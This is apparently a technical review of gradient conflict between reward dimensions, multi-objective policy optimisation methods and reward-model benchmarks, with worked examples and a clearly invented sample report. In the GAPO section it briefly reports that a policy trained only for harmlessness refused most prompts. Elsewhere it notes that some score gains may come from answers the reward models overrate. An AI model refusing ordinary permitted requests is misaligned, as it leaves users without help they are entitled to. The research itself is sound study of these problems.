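In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained models on each of three image-recognition tasks alongside different random sets of other tasks. They measured conflict by the cosine between the task's own gradient and the total gradient, averaged over 200 batches, where a lower cosine means more conflict. More conflict was associated with several signs of worse optimization, such as a more sharply curved loss surface, but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For recognising kinds of fish, the set of tasks with the most conflict gave the best test accuracy.

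Their explanation is that joint training mainly changes how well a model generalises. Jointly trained models differed from separately trained ones in test accuracy within a few passes through the data, even when their training losses were equal. Neither gradients of the training loss nor a lookahead test on training batches can detect this difference, so it is safer to calculate the lookahead loss on held-out pairs.

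Elich and colleagues found conflicts between images within a single task. Networks learn single tasks well despite such conflicts, so a negative cosine can't be enough to cause damage. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* also reports that conflict didn't correlate well with performance at any stage of training.

### Damage without conflict

A cosine near zero doesn't rule out damage either. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained a network to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys. The gradients for the two properties had an average cosine of −0.0002. As the resistivity data grew from 5,000 samples to 25,000, the share of the variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 87% to 76%. The imbalance between the datasets probably caused this drop, rather than the direction of the gradients.

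Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, found something similar with preference data. They used DPO to train Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and also creates them. At 7 billion parameters, the gradients for the two abilities had an average cosine of −0.0001, and 47.5% of the cosines were negative. Each batch held a single preference pair, so noise could have hidden a conflict. But they also measured cosines within each ability, which averaged 0.040 and 0.006. Using these values to correct for noise gives a cosine of about −0.006, still very close to zero. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the cosines averaged −0.003, and 80% were negative. If its gradients were equally noisy, the corrected cosine would be about −0.2, a mild conflict.

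Training the larger model only to answer questions raised its score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6. Training it to answer questions and create images together erased the gain. Rao and Rachuri blame the lengths of the gradients, because those for creating images were about 14 times as long and dominated the update. PCGrad, which removes conflict between gradients, didn't help, as expected when there is almost none to remove. But rebalancing the lengths brought back a gain of only 0.01 to 0.04, which wasn't statistically significant. If length were the main cause, rebalancing should have restored much more of the 0.26. The original gain also wouldn't pass a strict correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

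An average over the whole network can also hide a conflict in one part of it. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, a language model trained on several subjects got worse at mathematics late in training. The cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero throughout, but the gradients consistently conflicted in some components. The paper treats these local conflicts only as a hint about where the damage arose.

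Strong conflict does predict damage in at least one simple setting. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trains simulated electrical circuits on one task and then on a second, which ranges from identical to exactly reversed. The more the second task opposed the first, the more the two tasks' gradients conflicted and the more the circuits forgot of the first task. Reversed tasks are an extreme case, but the cross-scores of Tanwar and Atanasova's small models suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness can come close to it.

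Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues, who trained language models on a mix of languages and kinds of text, describe conflict as common in image networks and small language models but rare in large language models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added examples of a rare task to ordinary language training and measured the cosine between the gradients from unrelated text and the task's direction. The cosine averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters, where it varied widely between batches, and almost exactly zero in a model with a billion.

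None of the studies in this dispute trained a reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed runs would be a good place to start measuring gradient cosines, because mixed training lowered accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 6 points across the six networks. The measurements would show whether the networks with the most conflict also lost the most accuracy.

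## How reward dimensions pull a policy in different directions

Once a reward model has finished training, its dimensions can no longer make each other's predictions less accurate, but they can still push a policy in opposite directions. The reward model affects the policy's gradients only through its scores, so even two hand-written scoring formulas can conflict in this way.

### One gradient for each dimension

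Suppose the policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt, and response $y_n$ has an advantage of $A_k(y_n)$ on dimension $k$. Let $\pi_\theta(y_n)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ writes that response. The policy gradient for dimension $k$ is

$$g_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{n=1}^{G} A_k(y_n)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_n)$$

The last factor, the log-probability gradient, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the response's probability fastest. The policy moves in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Every dimension uses the same responses and the same log-probability gradients, so the policy gradients of two dimensions can differ only because their advantages differ.

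Here are four responses to one prompt, with opposite scores for helpfulness and safety:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Helpfulness advantage | Safety advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1.34 | 1.34 |

With equal weights, every combined advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. Unequal weights don't produce a compromise either. Weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety give combined advantages of 0.54, 0.18, −0.18 and −0.54. These are the helpfulness advantages multiplied by 0.4, so the policy trains only for helpfulness, but with a weaker signal.

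If the policy also writes a fifth response that scores 4 on both dimensions, that response's two advantages sum to 2.06, and those of each other response sum to −0.51. Training then makes the fifth response more likely and the other four less likely, even though those four still have opposed advantages on the two dimensions.

The scores also give a rough estimate of the cosine between the two policy gradients. If the log-probability gradients of the responses all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine equals the correlation between the two lists of advantages. This correlation is −1 for the first four responses and −0.47 for all five.

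### What the conflict depends on

A conflict between policy gradients may come from the reward model, but it also depends on the policy, the prompts and the optimiser (the rule that turns scores into an update).

If careful human raters gave all four responses a 3 for safety, the reward model's safety scores would be wrong and the conflict would result from that error. If the raters agreed with the scores, the conflict would reflect a real trade-off among these responses. Even then, a policy that also wrote the fifth response would learn something from the prompt without any change to the reward model.

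The choice of prompts matters because the usual formula for advantages divides by the standard deviation of the scores. On a question about grammar, four responses might have safety scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. These produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so safety differences too small to matter can cancel the whole helpfulness signal.

Whether that happens depends on the optimiser. GRPO, a common method, adds up the rewards and then calculates one advantage per response. The sums for the grammar question are 7.00, 6.01, 5.02 and 4.03, so the policy learns to be more helpful, with almost no influence from safety. GDPO, a later method, calculates a separate advantage for each dimension and then adds them, which gives zero for this question. GDPO does better when the dimensions have different scales. If the safety scores were 10, 20, 30 and 40, GRPO would optimise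 for safety alone, whereas GDPO would still give both dimensions equal influence.

### How often advantages conflict

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the conflict ratio, the share of responses with opposed advantages, while training policies on two tasks. In the first, the policy had to call the right software tool, and simple formulas rewarded correctness, the required format and longer reasoning. In the second, the policy followed ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and two learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

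Conflicts occurred with every starting model. In tool calling, they were concentrated early in training and faded quickly with some starting models, but lasted longer or peaked later with others. Adding the format reward to the other two rewards raised the conflict ratio early in training. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted throughout training.

The tool-calling reward formulas never changed, so that ratio rose and fell mainly because the policy changed. It likely fell in part because nearly every response eventually earned the full length reward. When all the responses in a group get the same reward on a dimension, their advantages on that dimension are zero and can't conflict with those on other dimensions. Adding even an unrelated reward creates more disagreements, so the higher ratio with three rewards doesn't necessarily mean that format opposes correctness or length.

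The ratio for helpfulness and harmlessness was generally higher with eight responses per prompt than with four. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups allow more varied comparisons. But if scores are normally distributed, group size shouldn't change the expected ratio, because subtracting the group average leaves the correlation between the dimensions the same. The two runs produced different policies, which may explain the difference.

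GD²PO, the method in the paper's title, discards conflicting responses before each update. A strict version discards every response with opposed advantages, and a milder one discards only those where too much of the signal cancels. Both versions give less weight to prompts that lose many responses. In the example with five responses, the strict version would keep only the fifth and multiply the prompt's update by one fifth.

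In tool calling with two rewards, the strict version was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the better of GRPO and GDPO on each of three starting models. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 5.0 points over five runs, so none of these gains is convincing alone, although all three are in the same direction. In a more direct test, a policy trained on the half of the responses with the least cancellation reached 61.8% accuracy, and one trained on the half with the most reached 60.7%, compared with 61.6% for GDPO on all the responses. These differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

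For helpfulness and harmlessness, the gain depended on the number of responses per prompt. These are average scores over both dimensions and three test sets, for a 7-billion-parameter policy:

| | GDPO | GD²PO, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Four responses per prompt | 5.600 | 5.703 |
| Eight responses per prompt | 5.698 | 5.722 |

Sampling eight responses without discarding any worked about as well as sampling four and discarding the conflicting ones. A larger group is more likely to contain a response that is good on both dimensions, so part of the problem may be that small groups often lack one.

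### Balancing gradients that already agree

*ORPG*, published in September 2026, computes a separate policy gradient for each reward and combines the gradients. Its main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on Alpaca prompts, with separate reward models for usefulness and harmlessness.

Reinforcement learning usually uses clipping, which limits how far one batch of responses can change each response's probability. ORPG clips each dimension separately, so usefulness can stop changing a response's probability while harmlessness still changes it. Adding the gradients therefore gives a slightly different update from adding the advantages first.

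If the cosine between the two gradients is negative, ORPG applies PCGrad's projection, which removes the opposing parts. If it is positive, ORPG gives the shorter gradient slightly more influence:

1. Change each gradient's length to its square root, keep its direction, and add the two.
2. Rescale the result to the length of the plain sum.
3. Average the result with the plain sum, giving it a weight of 0.25 times the cosine, and rescale again.

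Suppose the two gradients have lengths of 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.6. The plain sum improves the first dimension by 18.40 and the second by 3.40, per unit of step size. ORPG's update has the same length as the plain sum and points only about one degree away from it, and it improves the dimensions by 18.34 and 3.46.

The researchers also trained versions without the balancing, without the projection, and without either. Each row gives the average of three training runs.

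| Version | Usefulness | Harmlessness | Cosine, first third of training | Cosine, last third | Updates in conflict, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 19.1% |
| Balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| Projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0% |

No version had any conflicts in the first two thirds of training. ORPG projected 6.5% of its updates over the whole run, and most of its gain came from balancing. The projection-only version never had a negative cosine, so it never projected an update and was in effect a second run of the plain sum. The small differences between the last two rows are therefore due to chance.

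All four versions had the same reward models, prompts and starting model, so the optimiser and the different policies it produced must account for the range from no conflicts to 19%. The versions with the most conflict also had the highest scores, possibly because they had already made most of the improvements that help both dimensions, leaving more of the real trade-offs. A low conflict rate among policy gradients is therefore not a sign of a better policy.

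These positive cosines are compatible with the persistent conflict that Liu and colleagues found on Alpaca prompts. If the cosine is roughly the correlation $\rho$ between advantages, a cosine of 0.66 implies that the advantages have opposite signs on about 27% of responses, using the formula $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Two dimensions can often conflict on individual responses while the average over a batch still improves both.

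Such small changes of direction raised the scores surprisingly far, even over several hundred updates. The same two reward models trained and graded the policies, so part of the gain may come from answers that these models score too highly.

*ORPG* also includes an independent comparison of GD²PO with GDPO. GD²PO scored 5.168 for usefulness and 6.458 for harmlessness, and GDPO scored 5.174 and 6.435, so discarding conflicting responses made almost no difference. Simply summing the separate gradients already scored higher than both on harmlessness, at 6.695. This may be partly because ORPG divides both dimensions' advantages by a shared scale, which keeps tiny differences in safety from being scaled up into large advantages. The separate clipping may also have helped.

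A second experiment, on mathematics, used one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. ORPG gave correctness priority and compared lengths only among correct responses, so a wrong answer earned nothing for being short. The starting model had an accuracy of 65.5% and used 3,165 tokens per answer. ORPG reached 66.7% with 2,554 tokens. GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO cut the length to about 1,500 tokens, but their accuracy fell to between 59% and 61%.

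A plain sum of gradients with ORPG's length rule reached 66.0%, so the method of combining gradients accounts for little of the six-point gap. Balancing also helped less here than in the first experiment. Removing it from ORPG lowered the score by 0.5 points, while removing the projection lowered it by 1.2, and balancing without projection did slightly worse than the plain sum. The finding that balancing matters most may therefore be specific to the first experiment.

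### Choosing how fast each dimension improves

Another approach is to choose how to divide the improvement between the dimensions. An older method, MGDA, uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. For gradients of (3, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 2) for harmlessness, this average is about (0.41, 1.65), and a small step along it improves both dimensions equally. Equal improvement is a drawback if one dimension has little room left to improve and the other has a lot.

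*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest average. The dimension with the longer gradient then improves faster. In the same example, helpfulness improves 1.4 times as fast as harmlessness when the gradients are divided by their lengths, and twice as fast when they are divided by the squares. To save memory, the researchers calculated the weights from the gradients of the policy's last layer, so the method can miss conflicts in earlier layers.

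They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and scored its answers to new prompts from the same dataset:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Both, with MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| Both, with GAPO (dividing by length) | 7.48 | 7.92 |

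Training for either dimension alone severely damaged the other, and the policy trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. But joint training improved both dimensions, so opposite effects in separate training don't rule out improving both together.

The policies were trained with the same reward models that scored these answers. GPT-4o still rated GAPO well on both dimensions when it judged answers to other prompts. However, for users who strongly favored one dimension, a weighted sum of the rewards did slightly better than a version of GAPO with adjustable weights.

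### Why supervised gradients look more alike

The cosines between policy gradients aren't directly comparable with those between the gradients of a reward model's dimensions, because reinforcement learning cancels the direction that supervised gradients share, as *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* showed in August 2026.

Let $s_n$ be the log-probability gradient of response $n$, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average for the group. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so

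$$\sum_n A_n s_n = \sum_n A_n (s_n - \bar{s}) + \bar{s}\sum_n A_n = \sum_n A_n (s_n - \bar{s})$$

When the advantages sum to zero, whatever the responses' log-probability gradients have in common cancels out of the policy gradient, and only their differences remain. For example, if two responses have log-probability gradients of (10, 1) and (10, −1), advantages of +1 and −1 give an average policy gradient of (0, 1), and the reverse advantages give (0, −1).

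The researchers measured log-probability gradients on mathematics, science, logic and programming, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 examples per task. Cosines between tasks were around 0.1 in supervised training and 0.001 in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the gradients' differences from the group average were about a tenth as long as the gradients themselves, which supports the claim that most of each gradient is shared.

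The higher cosines didn't mean the tasks were more compatible. Supervised training on the four tasks, one after another, lowered accuracy on logic from 31% to 9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 43%.

The paper also proves that the inner product between two tasks' gradients can't exceed the product of their typical lengths in supervised training, or the product of the typical differences within a group in reinforcement learning. The limit for reinforcement learning is much lower, but it doesn't limit the cosine. For example, the gradients (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an inner product of only −1 but point in exactly opposite directions.

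The paper argues that cosines are near zero in reinforcement learning because independent differences in a space with billions of dimensions are almost at right angles. This argument applies to tasks with separate prompts, but two rewards for the same responses use the same differences, so their gradients can be far from perpendicular, as in ORPG, where the early cosine was 0.66.

A direction shared by all the responses in a group can't explain a cosine of 0.3 between two policy gradients, though it could explain one between two regression heads of a reward model. Testers can also adapt the shuffling control for reward models to policies by shuffling one dimension's advantages among the responses to each prompt. The cosine should then be close to zero on average.

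Curvature may explain how a policy can lose an earlier skill even when the cosine is near zero, as happened with mathematics in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. Reinforcement learning on question answering and then on creative writing lowered the policy's mathematics score from 66.5 to 57.7. A short return to mathematics training raised it to 66.0.

According to the paper, the damage occurred because the loss for mathematics curves sharply along some of the directions in which later training moved the policy. At the end of the mathematics stage, the curvature along one such direction was four to seven times that along comparable random directions. These results come from single training runs. Each subject had its own prompts and rewards, so the damage arose in the policy's shared parameters and doesn't indicate a contradiction within a reward model.

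### Putting a robot's task first

Rewards for robots usually combine task goals, such as walking at a given speed, with regularisers, such as penalties for using too much force. The task goals matter more, because a robot that saves energy by standing still has failed at its task. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* builds this priority into a method called GCR-PPO. When a task gradient and a regulariser gradient conflict, the method removes the opposing part of the regulariser gradient and leaves the task gradient unchanged. It applies ordinary PCGrad to conflicts between two tasks or between two regularisers.

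Suppose that (3, 1) is the direction of improvement for the task and (−1, 0.5) is the one for a regulariser. These are the first-order improvements under three rules:

| | Task | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7.5 | −1.25 |
| PCGrad | 5.0 | 0.63 |
| Task first | 10.0 | −1.88 |

When the task has priority, it improves as fast as it would without the regulariser. The regulariser gets worse even faster than under the plain sum, so the rule protects only the dimension with priority.

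GCR-PPO scored higher than PPO, a standard method that trains on the total reward, on 10 of 13 simulated robot tasks, with an average gain of 4.6%. The gain was 1% for a quadcopter with almost no conflict and 34% for a humanoid robot with about 31 conflicting pairs of reward components. Across all 13 tasks, the rank correlation between the number of conflicting pairs and the gain was 0.74.

This is some of the better evidence that conflict between policy gradients matters, but it has two weaknesses. The number of conflicting pairs tends to rise with the number of reward components, so the correlation may partly reflect the difficulty of handling many rewards. GCR-PPO also predicts future reward separately for each component, and this change alone produced an average gain of 2.1%.

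On these 13 tasks, giving the task priority made no clear difference, since a version without it gained 4.8%. It mattered much more when the researchers added goals to two humanoid tasks, running and throwing:

| Version | Running | Throwing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of all rewards | +30.5% | −65.0% |
| Task first | +79.7% | +2.6% |

These conflicts came from the designers' choice of goals and the robots' physical limits, since no learned reward model was involved. Some goals were impossible to meet together, such as using very little energy and running with very long strides. Among the variants of each humanoid task, the amount of conflict was not significantly related to the gain from GCR-PPO, and the researchers attribute this to the impossible combinations of goals.

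## Reporting coherence alongside accuracy

Public leaderboards for reward models list plenty of accuracy figures but very little about whether a model's dimensions contradict each other. Figures on conflict appear mostly in papers about training methods. Lee and colleagues, for example, list the agreement between their reward models in an appendix, and Jang and colleagues give the correlations among their five image dimensions in supplementary material. Both used the figures as background to a new method, not to grade reward models.

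### What benchmarks publish

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 prompts into six domains: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties (questions with several right answers). In every domain except ties, the reward model must score the one right response highest out of four, so random guessing gets 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

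RewardBench 2 reports accuracy by domain, which is a kind of prompt, rather than by dimension, which is a quality of a response. Its top-ranked model scored 96.7% on safety and 84.6% on factuality, but those scores don't show which response the model would prefer if one were safer and the other more accurate. Measuring joint accuracy requires responses labeled on at least two dimensions, and RewardBench 2 has only one label per response.

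The ties domain measures more than accuracy. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a color of the rainbow, so a reward model should give them similar rewards. Part of the domain's score therefore depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

MRMBench, the benchmark that Huo and colleagues built, reports accuracy for each dimension. Multi-Crit, from Xiong and colleagues, adds joint accuracy and conflict:

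| Benchmark | Accuracy for each dimension | Joint accuracy | Measure of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | No, only for each kind of prompt | No | No |
| MRMBench | Yes, six dimensions | No | No |
| Multi-Crit | Yes, ten criteria | Yes | Yes |

Multi-Crit's results show why the extra columns matter. They include a judge called UnifiedReward-7B and the model from which its developers trained it:

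| | Starting model, open-ended tasks | UnifiedReward-7B, open-ended tasks | Starting model, reasoning | UnifiedReward-7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a criterion | 54.4% | 55.2% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| Gives opposite verdicts when labels conflict | 36.1% | 16.5% | 66.1% | 22.0% |
| Gets both criteria of a conflicting pair right | 17.3% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 13.2% |

Training this model as a judge was a modest success if measured only by accuracy. But it also made the model much more likely to favor the same response on every criterion, like the invented model that ranked every pair the same way on both dimensions. Guessing would get both criteria right 25% of the time.

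Two models can also rank differently on the two kinds of measure. On open-ended tasks, InternVL3.5-38B was more accurate than the much smaller MiMo-VL-7B (65.1% vs. 63.4%), but it got both criteria right on fewer of the conflicting pairs (33.7% vs. 39.5%).

### Probing a reward model with MRMBench

Many reward models have a single head, so they give no separate score for each dimension that could be tested. Huo and colleagues instead probe the trunk. They freeze the reward model, give it a prompt and a response, and train a new linear classifier on the trunk's final representation to predict how annotators rated the response on one dimension.

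Each of the six dimensions has its own classifier. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for the other five dimensions come from HelpSteer. The easy version of each task has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. Training the harmlessness classifier for an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 40 minutes on two processors.

One 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. No model did well on every dimension. RM-Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, scored higher than the larger model on correctness (74.5% versus 72.6%) but much lower on harmlessness (54.5% versus 90.9%).

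Some of these figures may reflect uneven labels. Five of the 16 models in the main results have the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%, probably because their classifiers gave nearly every response the more common label. On the hard version, two models got 17.9% on coherence, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Their classifiers probably failed to train properly in the single pass through the data that Huo and colleagues allowed. Probing results are easier to interpret when reported with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

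Probing also measures what information the trunk contains, but the head may not use all of it. A trunk could hold perfect information about harmlessness that has no effect on the score. HelpSteer labels the same responses on all five of its dimensions, so testers could easily add joint accuracy to MRMBench.

To find out whether MRMBench predicts training results, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two starting networks and five amounts of preference data. They then used each one to train the same policy. For every dimension, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. They also compared benchmarks by how well they predicted the policy's overall win rate:

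| Benchmark | Correlation with the policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.34 |
| RM-Bench | 0.78 |
| MRMBench | 0.89 |
| Average of MRMBench and RM-Bench | 0.92 |

Ten reward models are too few to rank the last three reliably. The 95% interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.59 to 0.97. The models also differed mainly in size and amount of training data, so any test on which more data helps would probably have done well.

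Huo and colleagues also used the labelled representations to decide when to trust a reward. They grouped the representations by label, found the center of each group, and, during policy training, discarded any response far from every center. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3%.

### How well accuracy predicts training results

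Accuracy is a good guide when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 responses per prompt, and benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen responses at 0.87.

Benchmark accuracy is a much weaker guide to policy training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top reward models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies trained with them.

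Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. Suppose that one reward model gives three responses scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both have the same accuracy, but the variance of the second set is 900 times as large. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

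$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the average variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. If everything else is equal, a 900-fold difference in variance makes this minimum time almost ten times as long. The proof is about training on the raw scores, and GRPO's rescaling would remove the difference between the two sets in the example.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. The table shows four of the six.

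| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

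The negative figure for accuracy depends heavily on the artificial sixth model. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses produce the same ranking, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters more. Accuracy on other models' responses produces nearly the reverse ranking. Testers should therefore measure accuracy on responses from the policy they intend to train. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward eventually stops improving on the true reward and may get worse.

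In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that learn individual users' preferences. They used the reward model to guide the policy's choice of each token, rather than training a policy for each user. They then measured how often the combined system scored a user's preferred response above the rejected one. Kendall's tau between this rate and the reward model's own accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31. Ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models would therefore be the better guide 54% to 66% of the time.

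They also compared generated titles for research abstracts with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to nearly identical word overlap, between 45.9 and 46.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Showing the policy similar examples from the same user gave a higher overlap of 48.9. These results may not apply to ordinary policy training, because guiding each token requires useful scores for unfinished text, which an ordinary reward model may not give. Word overlap is also a crude test of whether a title suits its author.

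### Would coherence improve the prediction?

No published study appears to have tested whether dimensional coherence, in scores or in updates, helps predict training results once accuracy is known. Tsoi and Dönmez came closest with their conflict rates, but those rates describe the labels, and the study didn't compare reward models of different accuracy.

Other measures do seem to add something to accuracy, as variance did in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found another such measure by comparing judges' reasons with those of human experts. In one example, the prompt asked for advertisements of limited length. Both o3 and o3-mini picked the better response, but o3 had checked the length and gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini praised the emoji and gave none of them. Over the whole test, the two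 models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's match with the experts' reasons was almost 50% lower. Rewarding a judge for good reasons as well as correct verdicts improved the policies trained with it, most notably in creative writing. Coherence could plausibly help too, but it is a different property from matching experts' reasons.

A direct test could use a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities are related after removing what a third explains. Let $q$ be the quality of the trained policy, $a$ the reward model's accuracy, and $c$ a coherence measure such as joint accuracy on conflict pairs. Then

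$$r_{qc \cdot a} = \frac{r_{qc} - r_{qa}\,r_{ac}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{qa}^2)(1 - r_{ac}^2)}}$$

Suppose that policy quality has a correlation of 0.75 with joint accuracy and 0.70 with ordinary accuracy, and that the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. Controlling for ordinary accuracy, the partial correlation between policy quality and joint accuracy is 0.12/0.31, or about 0.39, so most of the 0.75 reflects what ordinary accuracy already predicts. Distinguishing 0.39 from zero at the usual 5% level would take about 28 reward models. Each would need at least one policy-training run, and a grader other than the reward models would have to assess the results.

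### Do the dimension labels carry information?

A simpler question is whether a reward model learns anything from the labels for separate dimensions. Kong, Xu and colleagues tested this in robotics in November 2026, in *Trusting Imagined Futures*. Their reward model predicts the overall value of a planned action from a generated video of what the action would do. It can also learn to score five dimensions: task progress, goal correctness, manipulation quality, safety and stability. In the test, the model had to pick the best of five candidate actions in each of 384 situations.

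As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels for manipulation, safety and stability among the examples.

| Labels used in training | Best action chosen | Situations out of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value only | 30.99% | 119 |
| Overall value and two dimensions | 32.55% | 125 |
| Overall value and all five dimensions | 33.07% | 127 |
| The same, with three dimensions shuffled | 29.17% | 112 |

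The model with shuffled labels made 15 fewer correct choices than the model with real labels, which suggests that the labels carried information. However, it also did worse than the model trained on overall value, which had no dimension labels, so wrong labels seem to reduce accuracy. The real labels' gain of eight correct choices over the overall-value model is therefore a fairer estimate of what they contributed.

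Both differences are small. If exactly one of two models was right in 100 of the situations, the difference between their numbers of correct choices would have a standard error of 10. A gap of 15 would then be 1.5 standard errors, and a gap of 8 would be 0.8.

The robots' performance provides some further support. Averaged over three runs each, policies trained on the selected actions succeeded 76.25% of the time with all five dimensions and 74.57% with overall value alone. A second network that vetoed risky choices also used the dimension scores, so the gain may come partly from better vetoes.

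Developers of language reward models could run the same check by training one version with real harmlessness labels, one with shuffled labels and one with no harmlessness labels. Passing the check wouldn't show that the dimensions are distinct, because shuffling the harmlessness labels could lower accuracy even if they merely repeated the helpfulness labels.

### An example report

The reward model and all the figures in the report below are invented. The model has a shared trunk and two heads. The test set has 500 prompts with four pairs of responses each, and people labelled every pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness, with no ties. The two labels conflict on 400 of the 2,000 pairs.

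| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, helpfulness | 79.4% | 77.0 to 81.8 |
| Accuracy, harmlessness | 78.6% | 76.1 to 81.1 |
| Joint accuracy on the 400 conflict pairs | 52.0% | 46 to 58 |
| Joint accuracy on the other 1,600 pairs | 72.0% | 69 to 75 |
| Conflict rate in the labels | 20.0% | 17.6 to 22.4 |
| Conflict rate in the model's scores | 25.2% | 22.6 to 27.8 |
| Gradient cosine, helpfulness and harmlessness | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 |
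| Gradient cosine, two helpfulness batches | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Gradient cosine, two harmlessness batches | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Helpfulness accuracy lost by adding harmlessness data | 1.2 points | −0.4 to 2.8 |
| Harmlessness accuracy lost by adding helpfulness data | 3.1 points | 1.3 to 4.9 |

The two conflict rates look similar, but the model's scores and the labels often conflict on different pairs. The model's scores conflict on 504 pairs, and the labels agree on 272 of those, so more than half of the model's conflicts are mistakes. On 168 of the 400 pairs where the labels conflict, the model ranks the responses the same way on both dimensions. Its ranking matches the helpfulness label on 100 of these and the harmlessness label on 68, which suggests that helpfulness is influencing the harmlessness score.

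After correction for noise, the cosine of −0.06 becomes −0.30, a moderate conflict. Without the two same-dimension rows, it would look negligible. Joint training also reduces accuracy on harmlessness, while the loss on helpfulness could be zero. The report should present the conflict and the accuracy results together, but they don't show that the conflicting gradients caused the loss.

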